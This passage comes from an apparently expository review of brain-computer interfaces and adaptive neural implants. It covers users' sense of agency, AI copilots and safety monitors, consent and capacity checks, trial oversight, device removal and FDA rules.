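| The hand he saw | Correct | 93.8% | 71 |
| | Opposite | 5.2% | 73 |
| The movement he felt | Correct | 97.5% | 74 |
| | Opposite | 8.8% | 65 |
| Both | Both correct | 100% | 84 |
| | Both opposite | 7.6% | 72 |
| | Felt correct, saw opposite | 68.9% | 59 |
| | Saw correct, felt opposite | 52.2% | 55 |

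When what the man in Serino and colleagues' study saw conflicted with what he felt, what he felt had somewhat more influence on his sense of control. Evans and colleagues' participants had only visual feedback from a screen, which may be why they were easier to fool. But Serino and colleagues tested whether the man would disown a wrong movement, not whether he would claim a correct one he had not caused.

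The study also examined the interface at its best. The participant had more than 800 hours of practice, and the team kept only 846 of 1,408 trials, mainly those in which the decoder had held the requested command for at least 0.6 seconds. The team dropped a session of 128 trials in which he repeatedly reported control problems and no feeling of agency. That session may be closer to what using a failing interface is like.

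The stimulated movement also changed the activity in his motor cortex. This activity reflected the movement he was attempting until the muscles moved his hand, and then it reflected the imposed movement more than the intended one. If he tried to open his hand and the sleeve closed it, the decoder's evidence for "open" weakened and its evidence for "close" grew. A safeguard that checks intention in this area after a movement has begun could therefore register the device's error as the participant's intention.

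### Measuring the sense of agency

*Hybrid brain-robot interfaces for enhancing mobility*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, notes that most researchers measure participants' sense of agency with questionnaires and that quantitative methods are scarce. A yes-or-no question is quick enough to repeat after every trial, but it forces someone who feels partly in control to choose. Interviews can reveal that uncertainty. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven users of an inexpensive EEG headset reported only partial or low control, and one said, "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it."

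Participants' confidence in their answers is a separate measure from whether they feel in control. When the man with the muscle sleeve was asked whether he had caused the movement, his "yes" answers fell from 94 to 5 percent if the virtual hand moved the wrong way. But he was about as confident in his "no" answers as he had been in his "yes" answers, so a study that recorded only confidence would have missed his loss of felt control.

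Implicit measures assess the sense of control without asking about it. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) had the same man watch a dot go round a clock face and report where it was when his hand began to move. He placed the start of the movement a median of 498 milliseconds too early when his own attempt had triggered it, and 384 milliseconds too early when the sleeve moved his hand at random. Researchers take the extra 114-millisecond shift towards the intention as a sign of agency. The shift is small compared with the spread of his answers, so the method can compare sets of trials but cannot show who caused a particular movement.

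Bertoni and colleagues found that his explicit answers and his timing errors both varied with the phase of a slow brain rhythm, about eight cycles a second, roughly a quarter to a third of a second before the movement. A faster rhythm, near 30 cycles a second, was related only to the timing errors, so the two measures probably capture slightly different things.

For the explicit answers, the researchers looked at trials in which sight and feeling disagreed. Given the same conflicting feedback, the participant was more likely to say "yes" when a brain rhythm had been at a certain phase beforehand. This was probably his mu rhythm, the one the Tübingen algorithm used to time its magnetic pulses. Stimulation that shifted this rhythm might change how much in control someone feels without changing how much control they have, but the data are only correlations and cannot show whether it would.

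To measure actual control instead, researchers have to change the participant's command and see whether the outcome changes.

### When an AI finishes the movement

The difference between how much control people feel they have and how much they actually have matters most when an AI completes what the person starts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, built two such copilots at the University of California, Los Angeles, and tested them with three healthy people and one man whose legs were paralysed. The man attempted to move his left leg to send a cursor left, his right leg to send it right and both legs to send it up, and he kept still to send it down. A decoder turned his EEG into a cursor velocity.

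The cursor copilot had access to the positions of the eight possible targets. It had learned through reinforcement learning in simulation to infer from noisy velocities which target a user wanted, and it added its own command to the user's. The second copilot worked with a robotic arm. A camera located blocks and the crosses on which to place them, and the user steered the arm above the table. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block.

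The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, in the version published in 2025, healthy participants reached targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. With the copilot, he also had a 93 percent success rate at moving four blocks in a set order, which he could not do without help. The supplement to the published study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), reports a lower success rate on a simpler task. With one block and one target, he succeeded in 10 of 32 trials with the copilot and in none of 32 without it.

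The supplement measures time, success and the number of actions, but not how much in control participants felt. Its closest measure of actual control is the number of actions that would have to change to turn a participant's sequence into the one the researchers had asked for. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) presents the AI as working out what the user wants. The team could check this in the laboratory because it had chosen the targets, but at home only the user would know whether the AI was right.

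A simple formula shows how a shared task can succeed with little input from the user. Let *h* be the velocity decoded from the human, *a* the AI's velocity and α the AI's share of control, from 0 to 1. The cursor then moves at

*v* = (1 − α) × *h* + α × *a*

This is a textbook form of blending, and the UCLA team may have used a different equation. Suppose the target is 8.8 centimetres to the right and the AI has guessed it correctly, so *a* is 3 centimetres a second to the right. The decoder produces a velocity of 1 centimetre a second, either to the right or, by mistake, to the left.

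| AI's share (α) | Time to target, human command correct | Time to target, human command wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 seconds | never |
| 0.2 | 6.3 seconds | never |
| 0.5 | 4.4 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| 0.8 | 3.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

With α at 0.8, reversing the participant's command adds six-tenths of a second, and the task still succeeds. The participant sees the cursor move steadily to the target on the right, the condition in which Evans and colleagues' participants felt most in control. If the participant had wanted the target on the left and the AI had guessed wrong, the cursor would still have gone to the right at the same α, against their will.

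An experiment without a brain interface suggests that blending a person's input with a computer's can increase how much control the person feels. In *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency during continuous body movements* (2021), Aoyagi, Wen and colleagues had people guide a virtual object by hand while a visual delay or a one-kilogram weight on the wrist disturbed their movements. Participants felt a stronger sense of agency when the computer corrected half of each error by displaying the object halfway between where the hand was and where it should have been.

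*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a single brain signal starts a fully automatic action. These systems can outperform direct control, but users in an earlier study preferred to have more control themselves. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, said that AI gives users a "dial" between agency and speed. He wondered whether people who hand over some control will feel detached from the result or come to believe they had wanted it all along.

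A team could check a copilot by occasionally asking the participant to choose a target the AI considers unlikely. If they regularly end up at a different target, the AI has too much control, even if the ordinary success rate is high. The UCLA arm would probably pass more easily than a heavily assisted cursor, because its blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart and the user had to steer to one of them before the automation took over. But the arm once picked up the wrong block in the paralysed man's early trials, when the software also scored blocks by the direction of his command.

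### The piano that played itself

Nancy Smith had the opposite experience. A car crash in 2008 had left her paralysed from the neck down, and she later joined a trial led by Richard Andersen at the California Institute of Technology. She had implants in the motor cortex and the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the interface played simple melodies such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Scientific American reports that it felt to her as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves". Andersen explains that the system had learned to detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to play.

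The notes came from her brain and were the ones she wanted, so she seems to have had a good deal of control without feeling that she did. A questionnaire on agency would have recorded this as a failure of the interface. The tune's familiarity may partly explain the missing feeling, since people who know a melody well often play it without thinking about each key.

People can misjudge when an action began by hundreds of milliseconds, as the man with the clock face showed, and the implant's supposed head start in Smith's case is about that long. Her experience is one person's report, and it does not show that the implant detected her decisions before she made them.

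Early decoding raises a practical problem even if the explanation is only partly right. People sometimes start to do something and then change their minds, and a device that acts on the first sign of a plan leaves no time for that. Designers could make it wait half a second for a signal to cancel. In Evans and colleagues' second experiment, with seven people, delays of up to a second did not measurably reduce felt control, so the wait might have little effect on users' sense of agency. It would still make some tasks impractical. For example, a pianist could not play along with others if every note came half a second late.

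The company Synchron says in unpublished work that its implant can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen. The device could use this signal to hold back the selection and ask again, which would leave the choice with the user. Correcting the mistake automatically would be faster, but the device would then be making the choice for the user.

### Confirmation steps and an unlocking phrase

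The simplest way to tie an action to an intention is to ask the user to confirm it. Suppose a brain-controlled selection takes 3.3 seconds, about the time Evans and colleagues' participants needed to reach a target, and the decoder is right 90 percent of the time. Without confirmation, one action in ten is wrong. If the user must confirm with the same decoder and its errors are independent, 1 percent of attempts end in a wrong action. But 18 percent end in no action, and the average time per completed action rises from 3.3 to about 8 seconds. Errors caused by fatigue or a loose electrode tend to cluster, so the protection would be weaker in practice. Confirming by another route, such as an eye movement, would help.

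Confirmation protects authorship less well when an AI proposes the content. One volunteer with a Neuralink implant, who cannot speak, uses the chatbot Grok to draft replies so he can keep up with a conversation. He can presumably reject a draft, but the ethicist Nita Farahany worries that a chatbot between a person and everyone they talk to will shape what they say, and through that how they think. Approving a sentence gives a person less control than composing it, although composing may take so long that the conversation has moved on.

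For speech implants, the danger is that the device says aloud what the user only thought. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* cites evidence that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain's speech-motor regions, which would make attempted speech a naturally safe signal to decode. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found a less complete separation when they recorded from the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech, and decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance. When two participants silently counted shapes on a screen, a decoder picked up numbers that rose as the counting went on.

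One of the two protections Kunz and colleagues propose is to train a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech. They were able to do this because brain activity also shows whether the person is trying to speak aloud. With this decoder, users have to attempt to speak, which is tiring for people with paralysis, and the participants preferred inner speech partly for that reason.

The other protection keeps inner speech as the input but locks the decoder until the user silently says a chosen keyword. The user says the keyword again to lock the decoder afterwards. The system detected the keyword with high accuracy, but the user has to repeat it whenever the system misses it. The user doesn't approve each sentence, so the decoder can still output a stray thought while it is unlocked. The keyword also doesn't prevent misreadings. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder got between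 26 and 54 percent of the words wrong.

### GUARDIAN

A confidence gate requires no extra action from the user at first. The decoder assigns a probability to each possible command, and the device acts only if the highest one passes a threshold. The gate fails if the decoder is overconfident. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) tested four EEG decoders on distinguishing commands to grasp, release, move and rotate. One was right only 35 percent of the time when it was about 94 percent confident.

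Their system, GUARDIAN, sits between the decoder and a robot and runs several checks a hundred times a second. It first makes the decoder less sure of itself by mixing its probabilities with an even 25 percent for each command. It then halts the robot in any of these cases:

- the adjusted probabilities are spread too evenly
- the signal contains too much muscle noise or other interference
- the leading command has changed too often over the last ten readings
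- the planned action is out of reach, unsafe or impossible from the robot's present state

With the settings for the most accurate decoder, the system would halt a command with a 70 percent probability as too uncertain if the rest were split evenly among the other commands, but it would let one with 80 percent pass.

Kim and Parker Jones ran GUARDIAN on recordings from nine people and removed one part of it at a time. They counted a decision as correct if the monitor stopped a wrong command or allowed a right one. The table gives the share of correct decisions for the most and least accurate decoders, which read 46 and 27 percent of commands correctly. The last row is calculated from those accuracies.

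| Version of the monitor | Most accurate decoder | Least accurate decoder |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Without the uncertainty check | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| Without the adjustment for overconfidence | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| Without the interference check | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Without the check for changing commands | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| Without the checks on the plan | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Decoder's confidence alone | 78.2% | 74.2% |
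| Halting every command | 54% | 73% |

For the least accurate decoder, a gate based on confidence alone did barely better than a robot that never moves. The full system did far better. Its uncertainty check and adjustment for overconfidence contributed most to the improvement.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In another of its tests, the best results for confidence alone were 57 and 70 percent for the same two decoders. For a third decoder, the published settings mix the probabilities so heavily that even a completely certain prediction would fail the uncertainty check, yet the paper reports that 32 percent of that decoder's commands passed. It is also unclear how GUARDIAN recognises wrong commands so well when the decoders' confidence is such a poor indicator of whether they are right. A test with people controlling a robot live would be more convincing.

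The checks take less than a millisecond, so the delay comes from the halts. GUARDIAN stopped between 52 and 71 percent of commands, depending on the decoder. A user would need two to three and a half attempts on average to get one command through, and some of those commands would still be wrong. With the most accurate decoder, halts rose from 49 to 58 percent over a 50-minute session, so the user would need more attempts towards the end, when they were most tired. Kim and Parker Jones acknowledge that frequent halts may reduce users' satisfaction and autonomy. Halts can also be unsafe for a person who depends on the robot to drink.

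GUARDIAN also keeps an audit trail that links the brain signal to the decoded command, the plan and the robot's action. After an unwanted movement, an investigator could see whether the decoder had misread the signal or the planner had chosen a bad route. The trail records what the software inferred the user wanted, so the team would also need the user's own account to check that inference, for instance from a button that marks an action as unintended. Such marks would catch wrong movements that people readily notice but miss correct movements that people wrongly believe they caused.

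## Consent, monitoring and leaving a trial

Participants who cannot always tell whether they or the AI is in control have to rely partly on what they agreed to before the trial and partly on the people monitoring it. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) explains that international guidelines such as the Declaration of Helsinki treat consent as a one-time authorisation that stays valid unless the participant withdraws it. This works well for a drug because the drug stays the same throughout the trial.

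Consent to a closed-loop trial can go out of date when the system or the participant changes. An algorithm that learns may follow a different rule in the sixth month from the one the participant heard about at the start. The participant may also come to depend on an implant they once agreed to give back.

Researchers have little experience with systems that change during use. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues (2026) report in *From trade-offs to translation* that controllers using prediction or reinforcement learning still rarely run in real time in people, because they need so much computing power. Most proposed remedies for outdated consent have therefore never been tried in a long trial.

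### Agreeing to a range of behaviour

A team can describe the limits within which a learning algorithm will act, even though nobody can list its actions in advance. For a mood implant, the consent form could state which brain signal the algorithm reads, what it tries to raise or lower, which electrode contacts it may use, the highest current and daily dose, and how often its rule may change. A participant who agrees to this has agreed to everything within those limits, including the extremes. To check that the participant accepts them, the team can ask whether they would accept a month at the maximum dose if the algorithm settled there. If not, the limits are too wide for that participant, however unlikely that outcome is.

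Permitted settings can still have unexpected effects. In Tübingen, permitted pulses meant to lower participants' responses had raised them half an hour later. The consent form should therefore also name effects the participant has not agreed to, such as needing much less sleep or losing interest in their family, even if permitted settings cause them.

### When to ask again

A team needs fresh consent from the participant when it changes an algorithm's goal, even if every limit stays in place. For example, a team whose algorithm reduces a brain rhythm that accompanies low mood might now want it to raise the participant's own mood ratings. Comparing the settings would not reveal this change, because the contacts, current and dose would stay the same. But the participant agreed to have a symptom treated, not to have their reported happiness raised. The team also needs fresh consent if it uses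 a new input signal or electrode contact, raises a limit, uses the recordings in a new way or learns of new evidence of a risk.

If an algorithm changed its rule daily and participants had to consent to every update, they would soon sign without reading. A team could instead test each new rule on recorded signals against the version the participant last accepted, and ask for consent only when the two differ by more than an agreed amount. Someone outside the engineering team should set that amount, since engineers who want to install an update have a reason to consider it minor.

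Participants must be able to refuse an update without losing their treatment, because someone who would otherwise lose the stimulation that lifted their depression may accept almost any update. If they can keep the old version, or return to a fallback setting they have already tried, they can judge the new version on its merits. Keeping old versions running takes engineers' time, so a team that promises this has to budget for it.

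Zhao and Lin recommend "dynamic consent", in which participants decide again at periodic meetings whether to consent. Participants can already withdraw at any time, and Zhao and Lin accept that this right allows for changed preferences, but they find that it gives little guidance once a device has become part of how someone acts. Scheduled meetings also reach participants whom a faulty algorithm has made too content to withdraw on their own initiative.

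### Repeating the capacity check

If researchers assess a person's ability to consent, they normally do so before surgery. In Haag and colleagues' review of closed-loop studies, only 5 of 66 reports examined how participants reached their decision. One team used neuropsychological tests and excluded some candidates because of doubts about their ability to consent. Another discussed the device and its alternatives for ten months before operating.

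An algorithm that acts on mood could impair a participant's capacity to consent long after that capacity was carefully assessed. The research team could repeat the assessment at fixed intervals, before any new consent, and whenever someone who knows the participant is worried. An assessor from outside the study might ask the participant to explain what the system is trying to do, how to pause it, what would happen if they did, and why they want to continue. The last answer is worth recording word for word, because the assessor can notice a change in what the participant wants only by comparing answers over time.

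A participant who fails the check should lose the power to approve new versions or higher limits, but keep the power to pause. Otherwise the team could use a failed check to overrule a participant who objects. Severe depression can lead someone to pause a helpful algorithm, but if pausing switches the device to a tested fallback setting, they will still receive treatment while a clinician talks to them.

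### Blinding without keeping people in the dark

In a blinded trial, participants do not know which treatment they are receiving. Blinding is very important in mood trials because hope alone can raise a mood score. But participants who do not know whether the algorithm is running cannot easily judge its effects on them, and many useful explanations of its behaviour would reveal whether it is running.

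The consent form can explain what will be concealed from participants. Researchers might tell them that they will spend three months with the algorithm and three on a fixed setting, without knowing the order, and explain who will know it and when participants will find out. Participants who consent on these terms have agreed not to know the order, so nobody has deceived them. The ADAPT-PD trial concealed only which adaptive mode was active.

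Blinding can fail even when the consent form says participants won't know whether the system is on. Haag and colleagues found three studies in which patients could tell whether it was on and three in which patients did not notice it. Another team reported having no data on patients' awareness of stimulation. Researchers can test blinding by asking participants to guess whether the system is on. If 15 of 20 guess correctly, blinding has probably failed, because chance alone would produce at least 15 correct guesses only about 2 percent of the time. Researchers should ask in the first days, before anyone expects a benefit, because participants who feel better later may infer from the improvement that the algorithm is running.

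Safety information cannot wait until the end of a trial, but a participant who received the message "current has been at its upper limit for an hour" would learn that the algorithm was on. Such messages could go to a clinician who knows each participant's phase, takes no part in rating their mood, and phones them if action is needed. This clinician could also reveal one participant's phase in an emergency without unblinding anyone else.

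The pause button is a smaller threat to blinding. Pressing it during the fixed phase would change nothing, because the participant is already on the fallback setting, so a curious participant could use it to find out which phase they are in. Researchers could ask participants to press it only when necessary, but some would then hesitate when they needed it. Losing a few participants' blinded data seems better than discouraging people from pausing.

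### Who watches a trial

The investigators see participants most often and can act fastest, but they want the study to succeed. A data monitoring committee of experts from outside the team sees the results for each group during the trial and can recommend stopping it. An ethics board approves the protocol and the consent form, reviews amendments and reports of harm, and can suspend its approval. Both work mainly from documents the investigators send them.

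Periodic committee review suits treatments that change slowly. If an algorithm updates itself daily, a committee that meets every three months will have about 90 new versions to consider each time. It would learn little about them from adverse event reports alone. It would also need to know how often each participant's stimulation current reached a limit, how many updates participants refused, and how often they paused the algorithm. A fall in the number of pauses is a reason to phone the participant, because it could mean that the algorithm has improved or that they have stopped noticing its mistakes.

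Stopping the algorithm for one participant requires less evidence than stopping the whole trial. A single event is enough to stop it for the participant, even before anyone knows the cause, because a false alarm means only a few days on the fallback setting. Stopping a trial may deprive other people of a treatment that works, so the committee has to judge whether the device caused the harm, usually by comparing groups.

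Studies of responsive stimulators for epilepsy show why trials need both prompt help for participants and a comparison group. In one long-term study covered by Haag and colleagues, 9.8 percent of participants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and two died by suicide. Most of those affected had a history of depression. A controlled trial with 191 participants found no significant difference in such events between people receiving stimulation and people receiving sham stimulation. Anyone who reports suicidal thoughts needs help at once, whatever the cause. Only the controlled trial could test whether the device raises the risk, and even 191 people may be too few to detect a modest increase.

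One of the epilepsy teams suggested that as mood improves, people may regain energy before their suicidal thoughts have gone. If that is right, a rising mood score does not justify monitoring a participant less closely.

First trials of mood implants have far fewer participants, so their stopping rules depend on a few events. Suppose a team could tolerate hypomania in 10 percent of participants but not in 40 percent, and the committee reviews the first six. The table gives the probability that each rule would stop the trial.

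| Stop if hypomania occurs in | True rate 10% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more of 6 | 47% | 95% |
| 2 or more of 6 | 11% | 77% |
| 3 or more of 6 | 2% | 46% |

The middle rule is a sensible trigger for freezing all updates while the committee investigates, because a freeze is easy to reverse. Ending the trial should require more evidence. Even if none of the six had hypomania, the true rate could be as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

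### What published studies say about ethics

Haag and colleagues examined how much of this appears in clinical reports. In November 2023 they searched four databases for closed-loop studies published since 2000 in people with neurological or psychiatric disorders. They left words such as "ethics" out of the search so that it would not favour papers that discussed the subject. They selected 66 papers from the 662 initial results and others found through citations. They coded each passage that raised an ethical issue, and noted whether the paper treated it as an ethical issue or only mentioned a topic such as data storage or side effects in passing.

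Only one of the 66 studies contained a dedicated ethical assessment. The others that used ethical language mostly stated that a board had approved the study or that they had followed regulations. Physical safety received much more attention, with 56 studies addressing adverse effects. Nine reported assessing quality of life before treatment and 15 afterwards. No study evaluated whether the system had affected participants' sense of identity, and none explicitly discussed participants' right to control their own mental processes. Haag and colleagues call this a gap between complying with regulations and thinking about ethics, and they want journals and regulators to require standard reports on consent, privacy and participants' experience.

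The review measures what researchers publish, which may leave out some of what they do. A team can spend months on a consent procedure and give it one line in a medical journal. Its sample also provides little evidence about the hardest cases. The review lists 59 studies involving implanted stimulators, but 21 of those stimulated the vagus nerve in the neck. The only study of a psychiatric illness used brain scans to give people with depression feedback on their own brain activity, without any stimulation. The lack of discussion about identity and mental control is therefore partly a result of which devices researchers had tested by 2023.

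### What participants ask for

People who have lived with implants have since written their own recommendations. The BCI Pioneers Coalition, a forum led by people who have taken part in trials of implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), published *OUR BCI* (2026) on 10 November 2026. Its members developed the recommendations in video meetings between October 2025 and October 2026. Ian Burkhart, who founded the coalition, worked with the sociologist Amanda van Beinum and the law professor Jennifer Chandler on the project, which had Canadian public funding. The participants set the priorities, and the academics organised the discussions and helped with the drafting.

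The document covers 13 areas, roughly in the order in which a participant encounters them. It recommends that, before seeing a consent form, candidates learn how to judge a trial's credibility, surgical support, financial protections, data practices and plans for after the trial, and that they receive contact details for other participants. A former participant can describe what a consent form usually leaves out, such as how it feels to give the device back. The coalition also objects to health professionals withholding information about trials, and proposes that sharing it should not count as recommending enrolment.

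Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, lists the requests on data and aftercare. Researchers should treat brain data as the participant's personal information and give participants access to it whenever they want. No embargo or non-disclosure agreement should prevent participants from showing the data to their own doctors. When a trial ends, researchers should maintain the device for a reasonable period, give participants plenty of time to prepare for any removal surgery, and set aside money to support those who need it.

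Access to data is especially valuable in a closed-loop trial because a doctor who takes over an adaptive implant needs its thresholds, its limits, the current version of its rule and a record of what happened under earlier versions. Without them, the doctor would have to start again with a patient who may depend on the result. Galen Buckwalter, one of the participants who led the project, gave a more personal reason, telling the news site The Record that researchers who hold his recordings "have a piece of me there".

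Some recommendations are vague. A "reasonable period" of maintenance could mean six months or the life of the battery. The recommendations also come from a small group, as the team acknowledges, and Chandler calls the document version one. The coalition wants a binding code of practice, and meanwhile asks research teams to turn the recommendations into written plans with named responsibilities, deadlines and funding. Each team would then have to specify how long maintenance will last before it operates on anyone.

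### Leaving with an implant in place

Participants in research may leave at any time without giving a reason. A volunteer in a magnetic stimulation study can do so by standing up. For someone with an implant, leaving involves several decisions:

- whether the algorithm should stop adapting
- whether stimulation should stop altogether
- whether visits and data collection should end
- whether a surgeon should remove the hardware

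A participant may want to stop the study visits but keep the stimulation. Zhao and Lin therefore argue that withdrawing from research should never count as agreeing to removal, even if the original consent form said the team would take the device out at the end. They do not claim the original consent was invalid. A participant can validly agree to removal before the operation and still learn something from living with the device that they could not have known when they signed.

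A woman known as Patient R had an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. She did not want to lose it, and after it was removed she described it as a part of her that could never be replaced. The case study *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) describes her as "robbed of her de novo agential capacities when the device was removed". "De novo" here means she had gained these capacities through the implant.

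Interviews with six of the 15 people who received such an implant in an Australian trial help explain how it could matter so much. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) describe electrodes on the surface of the brain that sent recordings to a unit below the collarbone. An algorithm fitted to each person estimated seizure risk and displayed a warning on a hand-held device. The system did not stimulate the brain, so the participant completed the loop by taking medication or moving somewhere safe.

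One woman said that the device "became me". Its warnings let her bathe and bake safely, and she felt that nothing could stop her. Another said it was always beeping and red. It made her feel ill all the time and unable to control what she was going to do, and she became depressed. Someone like the first woman could suffer a serious loss if forced to have the device removed at the end of a trial, while someone like the second might want it out much sooner. Gilbert and colleagues advise researchers to prepare participants and their families for either kind of change, and suggest that a team may decline to implant the device in someone who already struggles with how they see themselves and their illness.

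Zhao and Lin support their argument with the theory of extended cognition, on which a device can form part of a person's mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* goes further, suggesting that the right to mental integrity could protect such a device. Zhao and Lin concede that serious illness, childbirth or an organ transplant can also transform people, but think an implant differs when it connects directly to the brain, the person depends on it, it has become part of how they experience their own actions, and removal would take that part away. They do not estimate how often all four conditions hold. The case against automatic removal does not depend on the theory, because losing an implant that lets someone take a bath without fear of drowning harms them even if it was never part of their mind.

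A right to refuse removal does not help participants whose implants must come out for medical reasons. Burkhart, who was paralysed in a diving accident, had 96 electrodes in his motor cortex for seven and a half years. Newsroom America reports that he regained the ability to move his arm, then lost it again. Surgeons had to remove the implant in 2021 after an infection developed where a cable entered his scalp. In such cases, the team can still offer time to prepare, practical help with the lost function and, if medically possible, a replacement.

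Other participants keep their implant but no longer have staff to maintain it. This affects an adaptive implant sooner than a conventional one, because the adaptive implant's thresholds go out of date. If no one can reprogram the device or replace its battery, the participant must choose between surgery and a treatment that slowly gets worse. A fixed fallback setting helps here too, since more clinics can manage continuous stimulation than an experimental algorithm. The prospect of future operations can also influence decisions much earlier. Haag and colleagues mention a patient who chose not to activate a closed-loop system because of worries about frequent surgery to replace the battery.

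Several groups have tried to establish who owes participants what. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* reports on a 2022 workshop and a later paper. The later paper advises researchers to plan from the outset for participants' needs after the trial and to describe likely care and expenses in the consent process. *Brain Pioneers and Moral Entanglement* (2025) argues that participants entrust researchers with access to their brains and to otherwise private information, and that this creates special obligations for researchers and funding agencies, including providing continued access to technology that has helped. In Australia, Higgins, Blakely and their co-authors used workshops and a survey of an expert panel to produce national recommendations, all of which had high levels of agreement.

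Agreement among experts doesn't settle who pays for batteries, and an open-ended duty could make small trials unaffordable. A reserve fund set up before the first operation would at least limit the cost and remain available if the company failed. Participants' wishes receive little attention in the literature on device removal. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* found the principle of autonomy, explicitly or implicitly, in only 12 percent of the studies it reviewed, and only seven studies made identity integral to their discussion.

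### A protocol for an invented mood trial

In a hypothetical trial, twelve adults with severe depression receive an implant like the one tested in San Francisco. The algorithm may propose a new rule every two weeks but cannot change the rule in between. The fallback is a fixed pattern of bursts that each participant has already tried for four weeks. Each participant has written an advance instruction and named an independent person who can pause the algorithm.

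In a review of the safety of implanted interfaces, Tu (2026) proposes a set sequence for any new finding: confirm it, work out the cause, escalate it if necessary and record the outcome. In the invented protocol, the fallback usually comes before confirmation, because the algorithm would otherwise keep running while people investigate. Suicidal thoughts are an exception because a sudden change in stimulation could make them worse, so a psychiatrist chooses the setting. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to agree on them with psychiatrists, participants and its ethics board.

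| Event | Threshold | Who acts | How fast | Fallback | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant wants a pause | One press, no reason needed | Participant | Within seconds | Fixed pattern | Time and rule version; a reason only if offered |
| Suspect signal | Noise for 10 minutes, or daily dose used up by noon | Implant, then an engineer | Pause at once; review in 1 working day | Fixed pattern | Raw signal for the previous hour, current, rule version |
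| Possible hypomania | Under 4 hours' sleep on 3 nights running without tiredness, or a sign from the advance instruction | Independent person, then a clinician outside the study | Pause the same day; assessment within 72 hours | Fixed pattern; lower current if the signs persist | Sleep, stimulation, accounts from both people |
| Suicidal thoughts | Any report, whatever the mood score | On-call psychiatrist | Contact within 1 hour; emergency services if there is immediate danger | Whichever tested setting the psychiatrist considers safest | Timeline, care given, report to the committee within 24 hours |
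| Update within the agreed range | Every proposed rule | Participant accepts or refuses | After at least 48 hours | Old rule | Plain account of the difference, and the decision |
| New goal, signal, contact or higher limit | Any such change | Ethics board, then participant | After approval and 7 days to consider | Old rule; fixed pattern during the consent meeting | Both consent forms, capacity check |
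| Doubt about capacity | Cannot explain the goal, the pause button or the reason for continuing | Assessor outside the study | Same day; second check within 72 hours | Fixed pattern; pause button still works | Answers word for word |
| Similar harm in several people | Hypomania in 2 of the first 6 | Data monitoring committee | Updates frozen in 24 hours; meeting within 7 days | Fixed pattern for everyone | Results by group, decision, reasons |
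| Participant leaves | Any request | Clinician outside the study | Algorithm stops the same day; no deadline for deciding on removal | Fixed pattern with maintenance, or stimulation tapered off under supervision | Separate answers on stimulation, data, visits and removal |
| Sponsor can no longer pay | One missed payment to the maintenance provider | Trustee of the reserve fund | Before any service stops | Fixed pattern at an ordinary clinic | Settings, recordings and device details, with copies for the participant |

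The sleep threshold includes "without tiredness" because depression often causes insomnia, whereas hypomanic people tend to feel rested after very little sleep. Using up the daily dose early counts as a warning sign because noise that resembles the target signal would trigger the permitted bursts too soon. A morning of severe symptoms could also use them up early. The participant would then continue treatment on the fixed pattern that afternoon until the engineer had looked at the recording, so the implant would have to reserve part of the daily dose for the fixed pattern.

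Before the first operation, the team could rehearse each row. Someone could call the on-call psychiatrist at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, feed recorded noise into a spare implant, and ask the reserve fund's trustee to arrange a battery replacement as if the sponsor had closed.

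## What laws and standards require

Most of that protocol would be voluntary. The main American and European device rules do not specifically require a team to appoint an independent person who can pause the algorithm, or to keep a reserve fund for participants' batteries. They do require official approval before an experiment with a brain implant begins and before many later changes. Most of the detailed advice on closed loops is in guidance and technical standards, which manufacturers may decline to follow, and it mainly concerns products for sale.

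### American rules for experiments

In the United States, the sponsor of a study of a significant-risk device, such as an experimental brain implant, must get FDA approval before starting (*§ 812.20*, CustomsMobile). The sponsor must also submit an investigational plan that includes a protocol and a risk analysis (*§ 812.25 Investigational plan*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

Writing a voluntary safeguard, such as a pause button, into the plan can make it binding, because most changes to the plan during the trial need approval first. The eCFR's *§ 812.35 Supplemental applications* sets out the exceptions. The table applies them to hypothetical changes in a trial of a mood implant, and the FDA might classify some of these changes differently.

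| Change | Likely procedure |
|---|---|
| Using a setting outside the plan to end a dangerous manic episode | Act at once, report within 5 working days |
| Improving a noise filter after it failed during the trial | Make the change, notify the FDA within 5 working days |
| Rewarding higher mood ratings instead of a weaker brain rhythm | Get FDA approval first, and the ethics board's where appropriate |
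| Making a sentence in the consent form clearer | Include it in the annual report |

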